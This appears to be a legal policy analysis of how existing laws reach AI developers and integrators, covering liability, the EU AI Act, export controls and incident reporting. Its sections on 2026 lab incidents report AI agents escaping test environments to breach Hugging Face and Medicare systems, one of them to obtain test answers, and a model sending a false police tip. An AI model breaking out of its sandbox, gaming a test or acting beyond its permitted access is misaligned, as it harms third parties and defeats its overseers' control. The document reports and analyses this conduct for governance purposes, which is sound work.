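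For high-risk systems, such as those that score a borrower's creditworthiness, the Act also requires the company responsible for the system and the supplier of its components to agree in writing on the information, technical access and help that the supplier will provide. The EU has delayed the duties for high-risk systems until December 2027, and for some systems until August 2028, according to *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Jordan Mills, 2026).

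A firm that turns someone else's general-purpose AI system into a high-risk one takes over the main legal responsibility for it. The original provider must then cooperate and share the necessary information, unless it had clearly forbidden high-risk uses. Such a ban again reduces legal duties, although the developer must still meet its basic duty to document the model.

Companies owe these duties to other companies, and neither the patient nor the borrower can use them to demand the documents. If a developer fails to supply the documents, the patient might argue that it broke a mandatory safety rule and that the court should presume a defect. She would have to show that the rule was meant to protect people against injuries like hers, which is debatable for a rule about documents passed between businesses.

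### Suing the supplier in the United States

Two US cases have tested whether people can sue a technology supplier instead of, or as well as, the company they dealt with.

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on the Character.AI app. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's operator, Character Technologies, and its founders and Google. The founders had worked on chatbots at Google before starting the company, and in 2024 Google rehired them and paid to license the company's technology.

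On 21 May 2025 a federal judge let nearly all of Garcia's claims proceed. She treated the app as a product to the extent that the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas expressed in conversations. Google argued that Garcia had not identified any Google part in the app or shown that Google had substantially participated in integrating one. Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product?* (2025) explains that the judge found it enough at that stage to allege that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to an app "designed and developed on Google's architecture".

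She also allowed the claim that Google had aided and abetted the company's wrongdoing. Garcia alleged that Google had known about the dangers since 2021 but still supplied cloud services. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, points out that the judge had to assume these allegations were true and could not consider what either company had since done to reduce the danger. Google maintained that it "did not create, design, or manage" the app or any component of it, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. In January 2026, Google and Character Technologies agreed to settle with Garcia and other families, so no jury decided whether Google had made a component of the app.

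A developer that sells access to its model in the ordinary way would be easier to identify as the maker of a component, because its model runs inside the product. It could also cite established American law, under which the supplier of a sound component is generally not liable for a product that someone else designed badly, unless it substantially participated in integrating the component. Developers would compare their models to steel or electric motors, which manufacturers can put to good or bad use. The comparison fails if the model itself is defective, and is weaker if the developer's engineers helped the firm adapt the model.

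The other case concerns discrimination. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than a hundred jobs at employers that used Workday's screening software. He was rejected every time, often within minutes (Chang, 2026, *Algorithm as Agent*). In February 2023 he sued Workday rather than the employers.

American employment discrimination law covers employers, employment agencies and their agents. The court rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency, because Workday did not find candidates for employers. In July 2024 the court accepted that Workday could plausibly be the employers' agent, because they had delegated to it some of their traditional work of rejecting and advancing candidates (Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026)). The judge distinguished this from software that mechanically applies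 criteria an employer has set.

In May 2025 the judge let Mobley invite other applicants to join the age discrimination claim. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that the federal equal employment agency supported Mobley earlier in the case, but that President Trump has since ordered it to stop using the theory that a neutral practice can be unlawful because of its unequal effects. Private plaintiffs can still use that theory. Bussing concludes in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* that a March 2026 order changed little. No court has yet decided whether Workday's software discriminated against anyone.

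The reasoning applies to a supplier that does the employer's work, so it is promising against an integrator. It is harder to extend to a company that only trained the model inside the screening software, because no employer delegated anything to that company and it may not know the model is rejecting job applicants.

The EU's Court of Justice reached a comparable result under data protection law in December 2023. It held that SCHUFA, a German credit agency, was itself making an automated decision when it produced a score on which lenders relied heavily. A borrower can therefore hold the supplier of the score to the legal limits on such decisions, even though a bank refused the loan. Here too, the ruling covers the company that scored the borrower, and a developer that sold that company a general-purpose model would be one step further up the supply chain.

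### When regulating only the integrator lowers safety

Who bears responsibility also affects how much each company spends on safety beforehand. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models this as a game between a developer and an integrator. A regulator first sets a minimum safety level for one or both of them. The companies then agree how to share revenue, and the developer chooses how safe to make its model. Finally, the integrator decides how much safety to add or abandons the product, in which case neither company earns anything.

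In the simplest version, safety is a single number. The product earns revenue equal to its final safety level, and each company pays the square of the amount of safety it adds. If the two companies share revenue equally and nobody regulates them, each adds 0.25, because adding more would cost it more than its half of the extra revenue. The product reaches 0.5, and each company makes a profit of 0.25 − 0.0625 = 0.1875.

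Suppose the regulator now requires the integrator's product to reach 0.49 and asks nothing of the developer. The developer can then choose to add no safety, because the integrator will still profit from reaching 0.49 alone, at a cost of 0.2401 against revenue of 0.245. The developer collects 0.245 and spends nothing, which beats its earlier profit. The product is now slightly less safe than it was without regulation, and the integrator has lost almost all its profit. A weaker rule reduces safety further, so that with a floor of 0.38, the product ends up at 0.38, almost a quarter below the unregulated level.

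Laufer and colleagues prove that in every game of this simple kind, some floor below the unregulated level will backfire, as long as both companies receive a share of the revenue. A floor at or above the unregulated level cannot backfire. If the regulator sets a floor of 0.6 for the integrator alone, the product reaches 0.6, but the integrator does more than nine tenths of the work and makes no profit.

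Rules for both companies work better in the model. If the developer must reach a safety level of 0.5 and the finished product must reach 1, each company adds 0.5. The product is twice as safe as without regulation, and each company's profit rises to 0.25. An informal promise could not achieve this, because the integrator moves last and would gain by doing less than it had agreed. In simulations of 49,686 games in which companies invested in performance as well as safety, weak rules again backfired when they fell mainly on the integrator.

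Laufer acknowledges in Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* that the model does not measure any existing law. Its most important simplification is that the integrator can make up for whatever safety the developer leaves out. The firm behind the dosing assistant, however, cannot retrain the AI model. If the developer neglected medical accuracy, the firm might have to abandon the product, and the threat of losing that customer would discourage the developer from cutting back.

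The game also assumes that the developer has few customers. A real developer serves thousands of businesses, most of them outside medicine, and is unlikely to spend less on safety because one regulator has set a standard for dosing software. The game leaves out competition between developers, lawsuits and companies that only pretend to comply. It also assumes that integrators never make an AI model less safe, although Williams and colleagues describe how fine-tuning can remove a developer's safeguards.

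The result is therefore a better argument against a light duty on integrators in every sector than against a strict rule for medical devices. It also matters for contracts. Under the EU directive, the patient can recover her whole loss from the developer, which gives the developer a reason to keep investing in safety. Much of that incentive disappears if courts let the developer recover the money from the firm under their contract.

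### Regulating the company closest to the use

Engler (2022), in *To Regulate General Purpose AI, Make the Model Move*, argues that regulation should focus on the companies that apply general-purpose models. Even a careful developer cannot guarantee that its model will work well for every purpose, from grading essays to searching legal documents. Rules for the model would also burden trivial uses, such as recommending clothes, and could not settle whether a company should build a particular product at all.

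Engler would require a developer that wants to sell its model for high-risk purposes such as medicine, hiring or financial services to give the buyer the model itself, with documentation of its data and training. The buyer could then test the model without limit and take full responsibility for the result. Engler thinks API access may be the worst arrangement for safety, because the customer cannot examine the model and pays for every test.

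Most integrators of the leading models still buy that kind of access, so the condition for making them solely responsible is not met. Open-weight models come closer to meeting it, but a small firm would still lack the staff and computing power to correct a deep fault. Engler also concedes that spreading models more widely would make deliberate misuse slightly worse.

Williams and colleagues focus more on developers, which generally have the money and expertise to reduce risks. They expect that rules for developers will need to address what other companies do to the developers' models, and that those companies will need direct duties only where they can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level. They are mainly concerned with dangerous abilities and missing safeguards, which makes the developer the obvious place to start.

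## Harm caused inside the developer's own operations

A developer can harm people who have never used its models or any product made with them. Most sector laws do not help these people, because those laws apply only once somebody sells or uses a product.

Suppose a developer is testing an agent (a model connected to software that lets it act on other computers), and the agent gets into the records system of the patient's hospital. The hospital has not bought an AI product, so a regulator has no integrator to question or deployer to hold responsible. Only the developer could have prevented the harm, and it has no relationship with the hospital.

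Outsiders may also know little about the models involved. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, expect developers' internal models to usually be more capable than the public ones and sometimes to run with fewer safeguards.

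### Who learned of the 2026 incidents, and when

On 16 July 2026 the model-sharing site Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI revealed that the agents were its own. It had been testing the hacking abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model, with some of its usual safeguards switched off. Arnold and Llerena explain that the agents left their closed test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems to get the answers to the test. OpenAI did not notice until well after the threat was over and the FBI knew about it, according to people quoted in iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*. Herbosch's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026) records that OpenAI also informed the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the EU's AI Act.

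On 30 July Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its model had compromised the systems of three organisations from a partner's test environment, after a misunderstanding about whether the environment had internet access, according to the law firm Sparke Helmore. In October Anthropic reported, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, that Claude had also taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations. In one case, Claude sent a false tip in July to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", Fortune reported in October.

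The main American regulatory response has been the FTC's demands for evidence from both companies, which it sent in October under consumer protection law.

The Australian case is the best documented, because the government gave parliament almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about it. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out the dates. On 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent that was researching medical spending entered a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. The agent did not have the usual safeguards of a public model. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past test and training runs. It emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, on 10 September.

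OpenAI sent that email to an address for security tip-offs from the public, and the agency's staff did not see it for almost 36 hours. Nine days passed before the prime minister's office and the national cyber security officials learned of the breach. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, made it public on 24 September and said that OpenAI had taken "way too long", according to *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (Kobie, 2026). *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that he also complained to Sam Altman, and that the government was checking whether the agent had compromised three other government systems.

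The government set up a taskforce and ordered a rapid review, neither of which requires a finding that OpenAI broke a law. It also plans AI safety legislation for 2027. No Australian authority is known to have charged OpenAI with an offence or fined it.

Almost twelve weeks passed between the breach and OpenAI's email. For up to eight of those weeks, OpenAI apparently did not know what its agent had done. A legal reporting deadline would not have shortened that period, because such deadlines normally run from the day a company finds out, but it could have shortened the four weeks that followed. Addressing the first delay calls for a duty to monitor agents while they run, which none of the ordinary laws on hacking or data breaches explicitly imposes on a developer.

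### Computer misuse offences

Laws against hacking apply to everybody, so a prosecutor does not have to show that a developer belongs to a regulated sector. Australia's Criminal Code makes it an offence to cause unauthorised access to restricted data or unauthorised modification of data held in a computer. The Medicare agent retrieved non-public files and, as OpenAI acknowledged in an email, created a small test file on the server.

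The prosecution has to prove that a person intended to cause the access or the modification, which Sparke Helmore thinks could be hard when a model acts of its own accord or outside its parameters. An agent is not a person in law, and the employee who asked it to research medical spending presumably wanted a report and did not mean it to enter a private part of a government server. Similarly, the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 requires the accused to know that the access is unauthorised, and the main American statute punishes intentional access.

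In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI had told its agents to hack something, but it intended them to attack a target inside a closed environment. That is lawful and a normal way to find out how dangerous a model is, so the instruction is less damaging to OpenAI than it first appears. Anthropic could make the same argument about a test that it believed had no internet connection.

That defence is weaker if the same kind of incident happens again. Australian law allows a court to attribute intention or recklessness to a company whose culture encouraged or tolerated the offence. If a developer knows that its agents have broken out of a certain kind of test and runs the same test again without changing anything, a prosecutor has a much better case. Disclosing the first incident also makes it harder for the developer to claim that it didn't know about the risk the second time.

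Evidence is another obstacle. Australia's computer offences can cover acts abroad that have results in Australia, but the logs and the people who ran the agent are in the United States. Sparke Helmore expects jurisdictional problems and delays because such cases cross borders. A conviction would punish a past intrusion, but would not by itself give the police a role in how the developer runs its next test.

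### Breach notification and cybersecurity duties

Data protection law requires the organisation that holds the data to report a breach. If an agent reads the patient's file, the hospital is the controller and normally has to report the breach within 72 hours under the GDPR. The developer has no such duty merely because its agent caused the breach. If the agent copied patients' files to the developer's servers, the developer would have duties too, because it would then hold the files.

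In the Medicare case these rules probably did not apply to anyone. Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) reports that OpenAI said its model had reached aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that neither side had found evidence that it accessed personal records. A developer's agent can therefore break into a government computer without triggering any duty under privacy law, if the files it finds are not about identifiable people.

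Australians can also sue over serious invasions of privacy, under a right that parliament added recently. A claimant would need to show what the developer did and that it acted at least recklessly, and Sparke Helmore doubts that an individual could get the evidence. The firm advises organisations that suspect an AI provider of compromising their systems to ask the provider for information and consider contractual measures. That is sensible advice for customers, but an organisation whose systems a stray agent enters may have no contract with the developer and may not know whose agent it was.

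Cybersecurity statutes also put the duty to report on the organisation under attack. The EU's NIS2 directive requires organisations in important sectors, including hospitals, to secure their networks and to give an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours. The American Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 puts its reporting duty on operators of critical infrastructure.

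A developer might fall under NIS2 because of another part of its business. The directive covers online search engines, for example, and the Commission already treats ChatGPT as one under the Digital Services Act. But the reporting duty concerns incidents that significantly affect the covered service. If an agent from a separate test entered a hospital's network, ChatGPT's search function would keep working, so the duty probably wouldn't cover the intrusion.

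Legislators had good reason to put these duties on victims, because intruders do not usually report themselves. But a developer whose agent breaks into a system has a legal department and a record of what the agent did, and it is often the only party that could warn the victim. A rule requiring developers to warn victims promptly would be a small burden, and it would have helped Services Australia in August.

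California, New York and Illinois require the developers of the most advanced models to report any "critical safety incident", a term all three define identically. Arnold and Llerena doubt that the Hugging Face breach met the definition. Three of the definition's four categories require actual harm, which at the upper end means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage. The fourth applies when, outside a test designed to elicit the behaviour, a model deceives its developer to evade control in a way that shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

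OpenAI's agents may have deceived the company, or they may have used every available means to finish the task without hiding anything. The test was designed to measure hacking ability, not to provoke an escape. Catastrophic risk is the hardest condition to prove, since nobody was hurt and the financial damage was limited. Arnold and Llerena object that officials need a report to find out whether these conditions are met, so it makes no sense to require a report only when they are. Even a mandatory report would contain little more than the date and a short summary. Arnold and Llerena propose that developers report loss of control without waiting for harm, which seems right for models that nobody outside the company can study.

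### The AI Act's research exemption

The EU's AI Act comes closest to covering these incidents, because it places duties on the developers of general-purpose models. Developers whose models pose systemic risk must assess and reduce that risk, and must report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

DLA Piper (2025) sets out the Act's general definition of a serious incident, which covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights obligations, and serious harm to property or the environment. The Medicare breach does not fit easily into any of these categories. The voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, specifically covers serious cybersecurity breaches and gives a company five days to report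 one after learning that its model was involved. OpenAI's report would have been due by 17 August if the portal had belonged to an EU country, the breach had been serious enough and the Act had covered the agent.

Whether the Act covers such an agent is in dispute. The Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a company places a model on the market or puts it into service. A separate exemption protects models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research and development. The definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers argue these provisions exclude the summer's incidents because they happened during tests.

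Pistillo, who wrote before the incidents, reads the exemptions more narrowly. "Putting into service" includes supplying a system for a company's own use in the EU, so a developer whose European staff use an internal agent may have put it into service without selling it. The preamble adds that a model counts as placed on the market once its developer builds it into a system that it puts into service. It makes an exception for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights.

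He also argues that the scientific exemption requires science to be the only purpose. A company that uses a model to improve its next product is doing product research, which loses its protection once the model is in service. He bases this distinction on the EU's chemicals regulation, where scientific research means work on small quantities under controlled conditions. By that standard, an agent that has reached somebody else's server is no longer under controlled conditions. The analogy is suggestive, but a court need not interpret a software law through a chemicals law.

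Pistillo accepts that testing before internal use arguably remains exempt. On his reading, an agent that employees use for their daily work can fall under the Act, while the same agent in a pre-release hacking test does not. This boundary is awkward because developers remove safeguards for exactly such tests. According to OpenAI's technical report, quoted in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026), the model with the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face breach was an "internal-only research model".

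The Commission has two ways around the testing exemption. The first is that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and Hugging Face's servers are a real-world setting. But the Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial outside a laboratory or simulation, and OpenAI did not plan to test its agents on Hugging Face.

The better argument rests on the developer's duty to manage risk. Once the Act covers a model, the developer must assess and reduce systemic risk over the model's whole life, including development before release. A developer that lets a future product out of its test environment may have failed in that duty, even if the test was research. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that people familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment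 during internal research. This argument works for a model that the developer later sells in the EU, but it is much weaker for a research model that never leaves the company.

### The Commission's inquiries

OpenAI and Anthropic first gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. Constantin, citing Euronews, writes that the AI Office considered them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. On 9 October the European Commission convened its scientific panel on AI to discuss models that had escaped control. Five days later Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, announced in Dublin that the AI Office had begun enforcing the rules. She did not name the companies, but Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) identified them the same day.

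Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson replied that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers. The Commission had asked whether the breaches affected any organisations based in the EU. If they did, its claim to act would be stronger. A formal case could end in a fine of up to 3 per cent of a company's annual sales. The Commission would also have to take a position on the research exemption, and the companies could challenge that position in court.

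### Inspecting an unreleased model

Most of these laws could let an authority get some information about an unreleased model, but only the AI Act was written to let officials test the model.

| Law | What an authority could obtain | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Computer misuse | Logs, messages and possibly a copy of the model, as evidence | The police must suspect a crime, and foreign police need American help |
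| Data protection | Records of the training data and access to equipment | The inquiry must concern personal data |
| EU cybersecurity law | Security audits of the developer's networks | The developer must run a covered service |
| US consumer protection | Documents and testimony | The FTC must be looking into a possible unfair or deceptive practice |
| EU AI Act | Access to the model for evaluation | The Act must cover the model |

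Data protection law already applies during training, so a data protection authority could in principle examine an unreleased model. However, the authority would have no reason to test whether the model can break out of a closed environment.

The Commission can obtain access to general-purpose models to evaluate them, as WSGR's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains. A regulation in force since 10 August 2026 covers the technical means developers must use to provide that access and the appointment of independent experts, according to Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. OpenAI and Anthropic already sell models in the EU, so the Commission can question them as providers of those models. To demand access to a research model that neither company has released, it would first have to show that the exemption does not apply. The developer holds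 most of the facts that decide this, such as who used the model and for what purpose.

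## Powers that attach to the model or its developer

Some powers apply to an AI developer because of what it has built or where it sells its products. Officials can use them without first tying the developer to a patient, a bank or a misleading advertisement. The most forceful use so far was under American export control law, which officials had mostly applied to chips, machinery and military technology.

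### The American order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic launched Fable 5, which gave general users the abilities of its powerful Mythos line. Three days later the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered the company to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for "any foreign national, whether inside or outside of the United States". The order even covered Anthropic's foreign employees, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI. The government cited national security. It also disagreed with Anthropic about a suspected jailbreak (a way of getting round a model's safeguards) that adversaries might have exploited.

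Anthropic could not tell foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 1 July, after 19 days. A University of Surrey press release describes the order as a licence requirement and reports that legal commentators considered it a first for export controls.

Few firms can have built products on Fable 5 in three days, so the order did less damage than the same order against an older model would have. If the order had covered a model that the British firm behind the patient's dosing assistant had relied on for a year, its hospitals could have lost the assistant overnight, and no British regulator could have restored it. In July, Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026) reported that the school's researchers had given MPs much the same warning.

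The government's justification referred to "emerging and foundational technologies", a phrase from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which directs officials to identify and control technologies essential to national security. They normally do so by adding an item to a published list. But the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls at the Commerce Department, can also send a company an "is informed" letter that imposes a licence requirement immediately and without public consultation. It sent one to the chip maker Nvidia in August 2022 over sales to China and Russia. Lutnick's letter had the same effect, though it is less clear which provision it was issued under.

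American export law is broad enough to explain the part about employees, because showing controlled software or data to a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export. It is harder to apply to customers, because someone who asks a chatbot a question receives an answer, not a copy of the model. In its guidance on cloud services, the Commerce Department has long distinguished between using software online and exporting it. The government could reply that the answers may contain controlled technology, such as a working method of attack. No court is known to have ruled on the point.

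The June order shows that an old statute can reach a developer within days of a launch, without proof of harm, market power or a medical purpose. The power is also blunt, because export law is concerned with foreigners and gave the government no direct way to protect American users from a faulty model. The controls and reported White House pressure on OpenAI to limit its next release both ended through informal negotiations, according to *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026). The paper cites the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who call this "presidential regulation" and consider it less transparent, accountable and stable than a statute or an ordinary rule. The episode shows rival developers that the government can stop a release, but not what they must do to avoid the same treatment.

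An executive order issued ten days before Lutnick's letter has a similar weakness. It asks developers to let the government see certain models before any other outside partner does. The arrangement is voluntary, and the threshold for which models it covers is classified.

### How a 2024 ranking of American powers has fared

Two years earlier, the Institute for Law & AI, a legal think tank, had looked for existing federal powers that could serve this purpose. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* ranks eleven by how much each could help the government track and license AI chips and the training and release of frontier models. The list deliberately includes long shots, and the ranking does not estimate how each power would fare in court. The table compares the top five with later events.

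| Power | Judgement in 2024 | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | Ranked first, and reasonably likely to see further use | President Trump revoked the order that relied on it in January 2025 |
| Export controls | Ranked second, with new uses likely soon | The Commerce Department restricted two Anthropic models in June 2026 |
| Emergency economic powers | Already the basis for proposed checks on cloud companies' foreign customers | The department is not known to have made the checks final |
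| Conditions on federal money | Reasonably likely | The government used its buying power against Anthropic, but not to improve safety |
| FTC consumer protection | Unlikely for licensing, somewhat likely for gathering information | The FTC demanded evidence from OpenAI and Anthropic in October 2026 |

The institute's prediction about export controls was the most accurate. It had even asked whether the bureau could tell a developer that its model would help make biological weapons and forbid its release, which is close to the question that arose in June. The institute saw the constitutional protection of speech as the main obstacle. In the 1990s, courts struck down export rules that barred people from publishing encryption software. The institute thought the government would have a stronger case for restricting a model's weights, because people cannot read them and they only instruct a computer.

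That argument mostly doesn't arise under current export rules, because they exclude software that anyone can obtain without restrictions. The power is therefore strongest against a model like Fable 5, which Anthropic runs on its own servers, and weakest once a developer has published a model's weights. It is also of little use against foreign competitors. RUSI notes that Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, is the most downloaded model family on Hugging Face.

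The Defense Production Act, the top-ranked power, has done less than the institute expected. The Act dates from the Korean War and lets the president direct industry for national defence. President Biden's 2023 order on AI used the Act's information-gathering section to make developers report on their training runs, security measures and safety tests. Critics said the Act was about production, not restriction. The institute doubted this objection but acknowledged that indefinite reporting requirements were unusual, because officials had mostly used the section for one-off industry surveys. The next president cancelled the order on his first day in office, before courts had to settle the matter.

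The government may use its purchasing power over AI developers for goals other than safety. The institute had imagined contract clauses that would stop contractors from releasing a powerful model until independent experts had certified it. Instead, the government designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after a dispute over using its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and Anthropic sued.

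On consumer protection, the institute correctly expected the FTC to gather information rather than license models. It also thought the FTC could pursue a developer for supplying the means to deceive if criminals foreseeably misused its product. The FTC's reversal over Rytr has since made such a case much harder to bring.

Copyright was among the six lower-ranked powers. The institute calculated that a developer that trained on 100,000 pirated books could owe up to $150,000 per book, or $15 billion in total, and that a court might briefly halt large training runs. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle such a claim and continued training models.

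The institute's broadest judgement, that existing law could not support a comprehensive system for tracking and licensing frontier models, has also held up. The June order required a licence for only two models, both from one company, and for less than three weeks.

### The EU's rules for general-purpose models

RUSI contrasts the American approach with that of the EU, whose officials can also demand access to a model, but under published powers. The EU's AI Act has a separate chapter on general-purpose models, which applies when a developer places a model on the EU market, wherever the developer is based and whatever purpose it claims for the model. A developer can do that by selling access through an API or by publishing weights for download, so the chapter can apply on all three routes.

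Under the EU AI Act, every provider of a general-purpose model must have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of its training data. Most must also keep technical documentation and share some of it with companies that build the model into their own systems. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test their models, reduce serious risks, report incidents, and protect the model weights from theft. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 calculations, but the provider can contest this, and the European Commission can add models below the threshold.

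The Commission has been able to enforce the chapter since 2 August 2026. Faegre Drinker's *Artificial Intelligence Briefing* (2026) notes that the first major amendment to the Act took effect that summer. The EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems, but the Commission's powers over models began on schedule. National authorities do not share these powers. A case would normally start with a request for documents. If the answers are insufficient, or the Commission suspects a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model through an API or deeper technical access, which may include source code.

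The Commission can then ask the developer to comply with its duties, to reduce a risk that the evaluation has revealed, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Act calls these "requests", but the Commission can fine a developer that ignores one, refuses access or gives misleading information. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with sales of €20 billion could owe €600 million. The developer can challenge the fine before the EU's Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it.

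These powers come closer than any sector regulator's to correcting the model itself, but they have gaps. The Commission does not approve models before release, and a recall cannot retrieve weights that people have downloaded. Developers that launched models before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The research exemption makes it uncertain whether the Commission can inspect an unreleased model. RUSI points out that the voluntary code of practice promises outside evaluators "appropriate access" without defining it, and developers are wary of giving the AI Office access because it is also their regulator.

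The chapter would help the patient with weak kidneys only indirectly. The Act defines systemic risk by a model's most advanced capabilities and by harm that can spread widely. The code names four such risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Wrong painkiller doses are not on that list, although the Commission could try to argue that errors affecting millions of people endanger public health. The saver's bad pension advice would be even harder to classify as a systemic risk.

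The firm that built the dosing assistant gains more. If the developer withholds documentation it owes, the firm can complain to the AI Office, which can fine the developer. That gives a small customer some of the leverage it lacks in a contract negotiation. The firm is also unlikely to take on the developer's duties by fine-tuning the model, because under the Commission's guidelines a company that modifies a model becomes a new provider only if the modification uses roughly a third of the computing power that went into the original.

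### The UK's clause on AI and cybersecurity

The British government has been considering similar powers for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates the duties of organisations that run essential services, such as hospitals, energy companies and water suppliers, and of some of their technology suppliers. On 4 September 2026, Howse (2026), in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill*, reported that ministers were also considering whether the state should be able to limit access to AI systems that seriously threaten national security. On 12 October the minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that the government was considering how the bill could cover "AI cyber and loss of control risks", and gave the reporting of near misses as an example (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*).

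The government tabled its amendment a week later. Accounts of the clause differ. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* presents it as a way to understand how AI-related cyber incidents happen and stop them recurring, with consultation and detailed regulations to follow. Smith (2026) reads it as a power to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their products, make them test their own models and penalise those that refuse (*Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*). On her reading, the developer of a model used by an energy company could come within the bill as a critical supplier.

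Both accounts may be accurate, since a clause that leaves the detail to later regulations can allow much more than ministers currently plan. When the government introduced the bill in November 2025, it already contained a power to designate critical suppliers, similar to the Treasury's power over suppliers to banks. Smith's reading is therefore plausible for a developer that sells a hospital or power company ongoing access to its model. She extends it to open weights, which is harder to accept because the developer supplies nothing after the download.

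Even on the wider reading, the bill is about the security of essential services. Regulators might be able to question the developer if an attacker used the hospital's AI system to shut down its wards, but probably not if the system recommended too high a dose without any security breach.

Smith objects that the government tabled the clause at the last substantive stage for amendments, leaving Parliament little time to examine it. She also warns about delay, citing research by the Centre for the Governance of AI that developers postponed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in the UK and 11 per cent in the EU, compared with the United States. Regulation may explain part of this difference, though developers also stagger launches for commercial reasons.

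The bill was not yet law at the end of November. MPs considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and peers were due to examine the Commons' changes on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). The bill's general reporting rules would require covered organisations to send a first notice of a serious incident within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72 hours, even if the incident had not yet interrupted a service. As drafted, the bill would also require digital service providers, managed service providers and data centre operators to warn affected customers. A model developer would have this duty only if it was also one of these.

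A month after the government tabled the clause, MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which found that the UK still had no legislative framework for frontier AI. The ten gaps they list include the lack of legal powers to obtain models, to control what developers do with them internally and to halt their deployment. They also want a clear duty on developers to prevent harm.

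### Frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois

The state laws that require reports of critical safety incidents also impose other duties. According to Ramzanali and Lenhart, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act make the largest developers publish their safety frameworks. Illinois will also require developers to hire independent auditors, and California will soon designate and oversee organisations that verify AI risks.

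A developer falls under California's law if it has trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations, and the heaviest duties also require annual revenue above $500 million. The state does not have to show what anyone uses the model for. But a developer that learns to train capable models more efficiently could stay below the training threshold. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. The law does not let the state block a release, so its main effect is to make developers write down promises that officials, journalists and courts can hold them to.

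A proposed federal bill would require reports at an earlier stage. According to Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2026), developers would have seven days to report that a model had tried to evade human oversight, get round safeguards or resist shutdown, or that someone had stolen its weights. Unlike most state definitions of a critical incident, the bill's definition does not depend on deaths or huge financial losses. It would probably have covered at least some of the escapes from test environments in the summer of 2026.

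### The dispute over a new regulator

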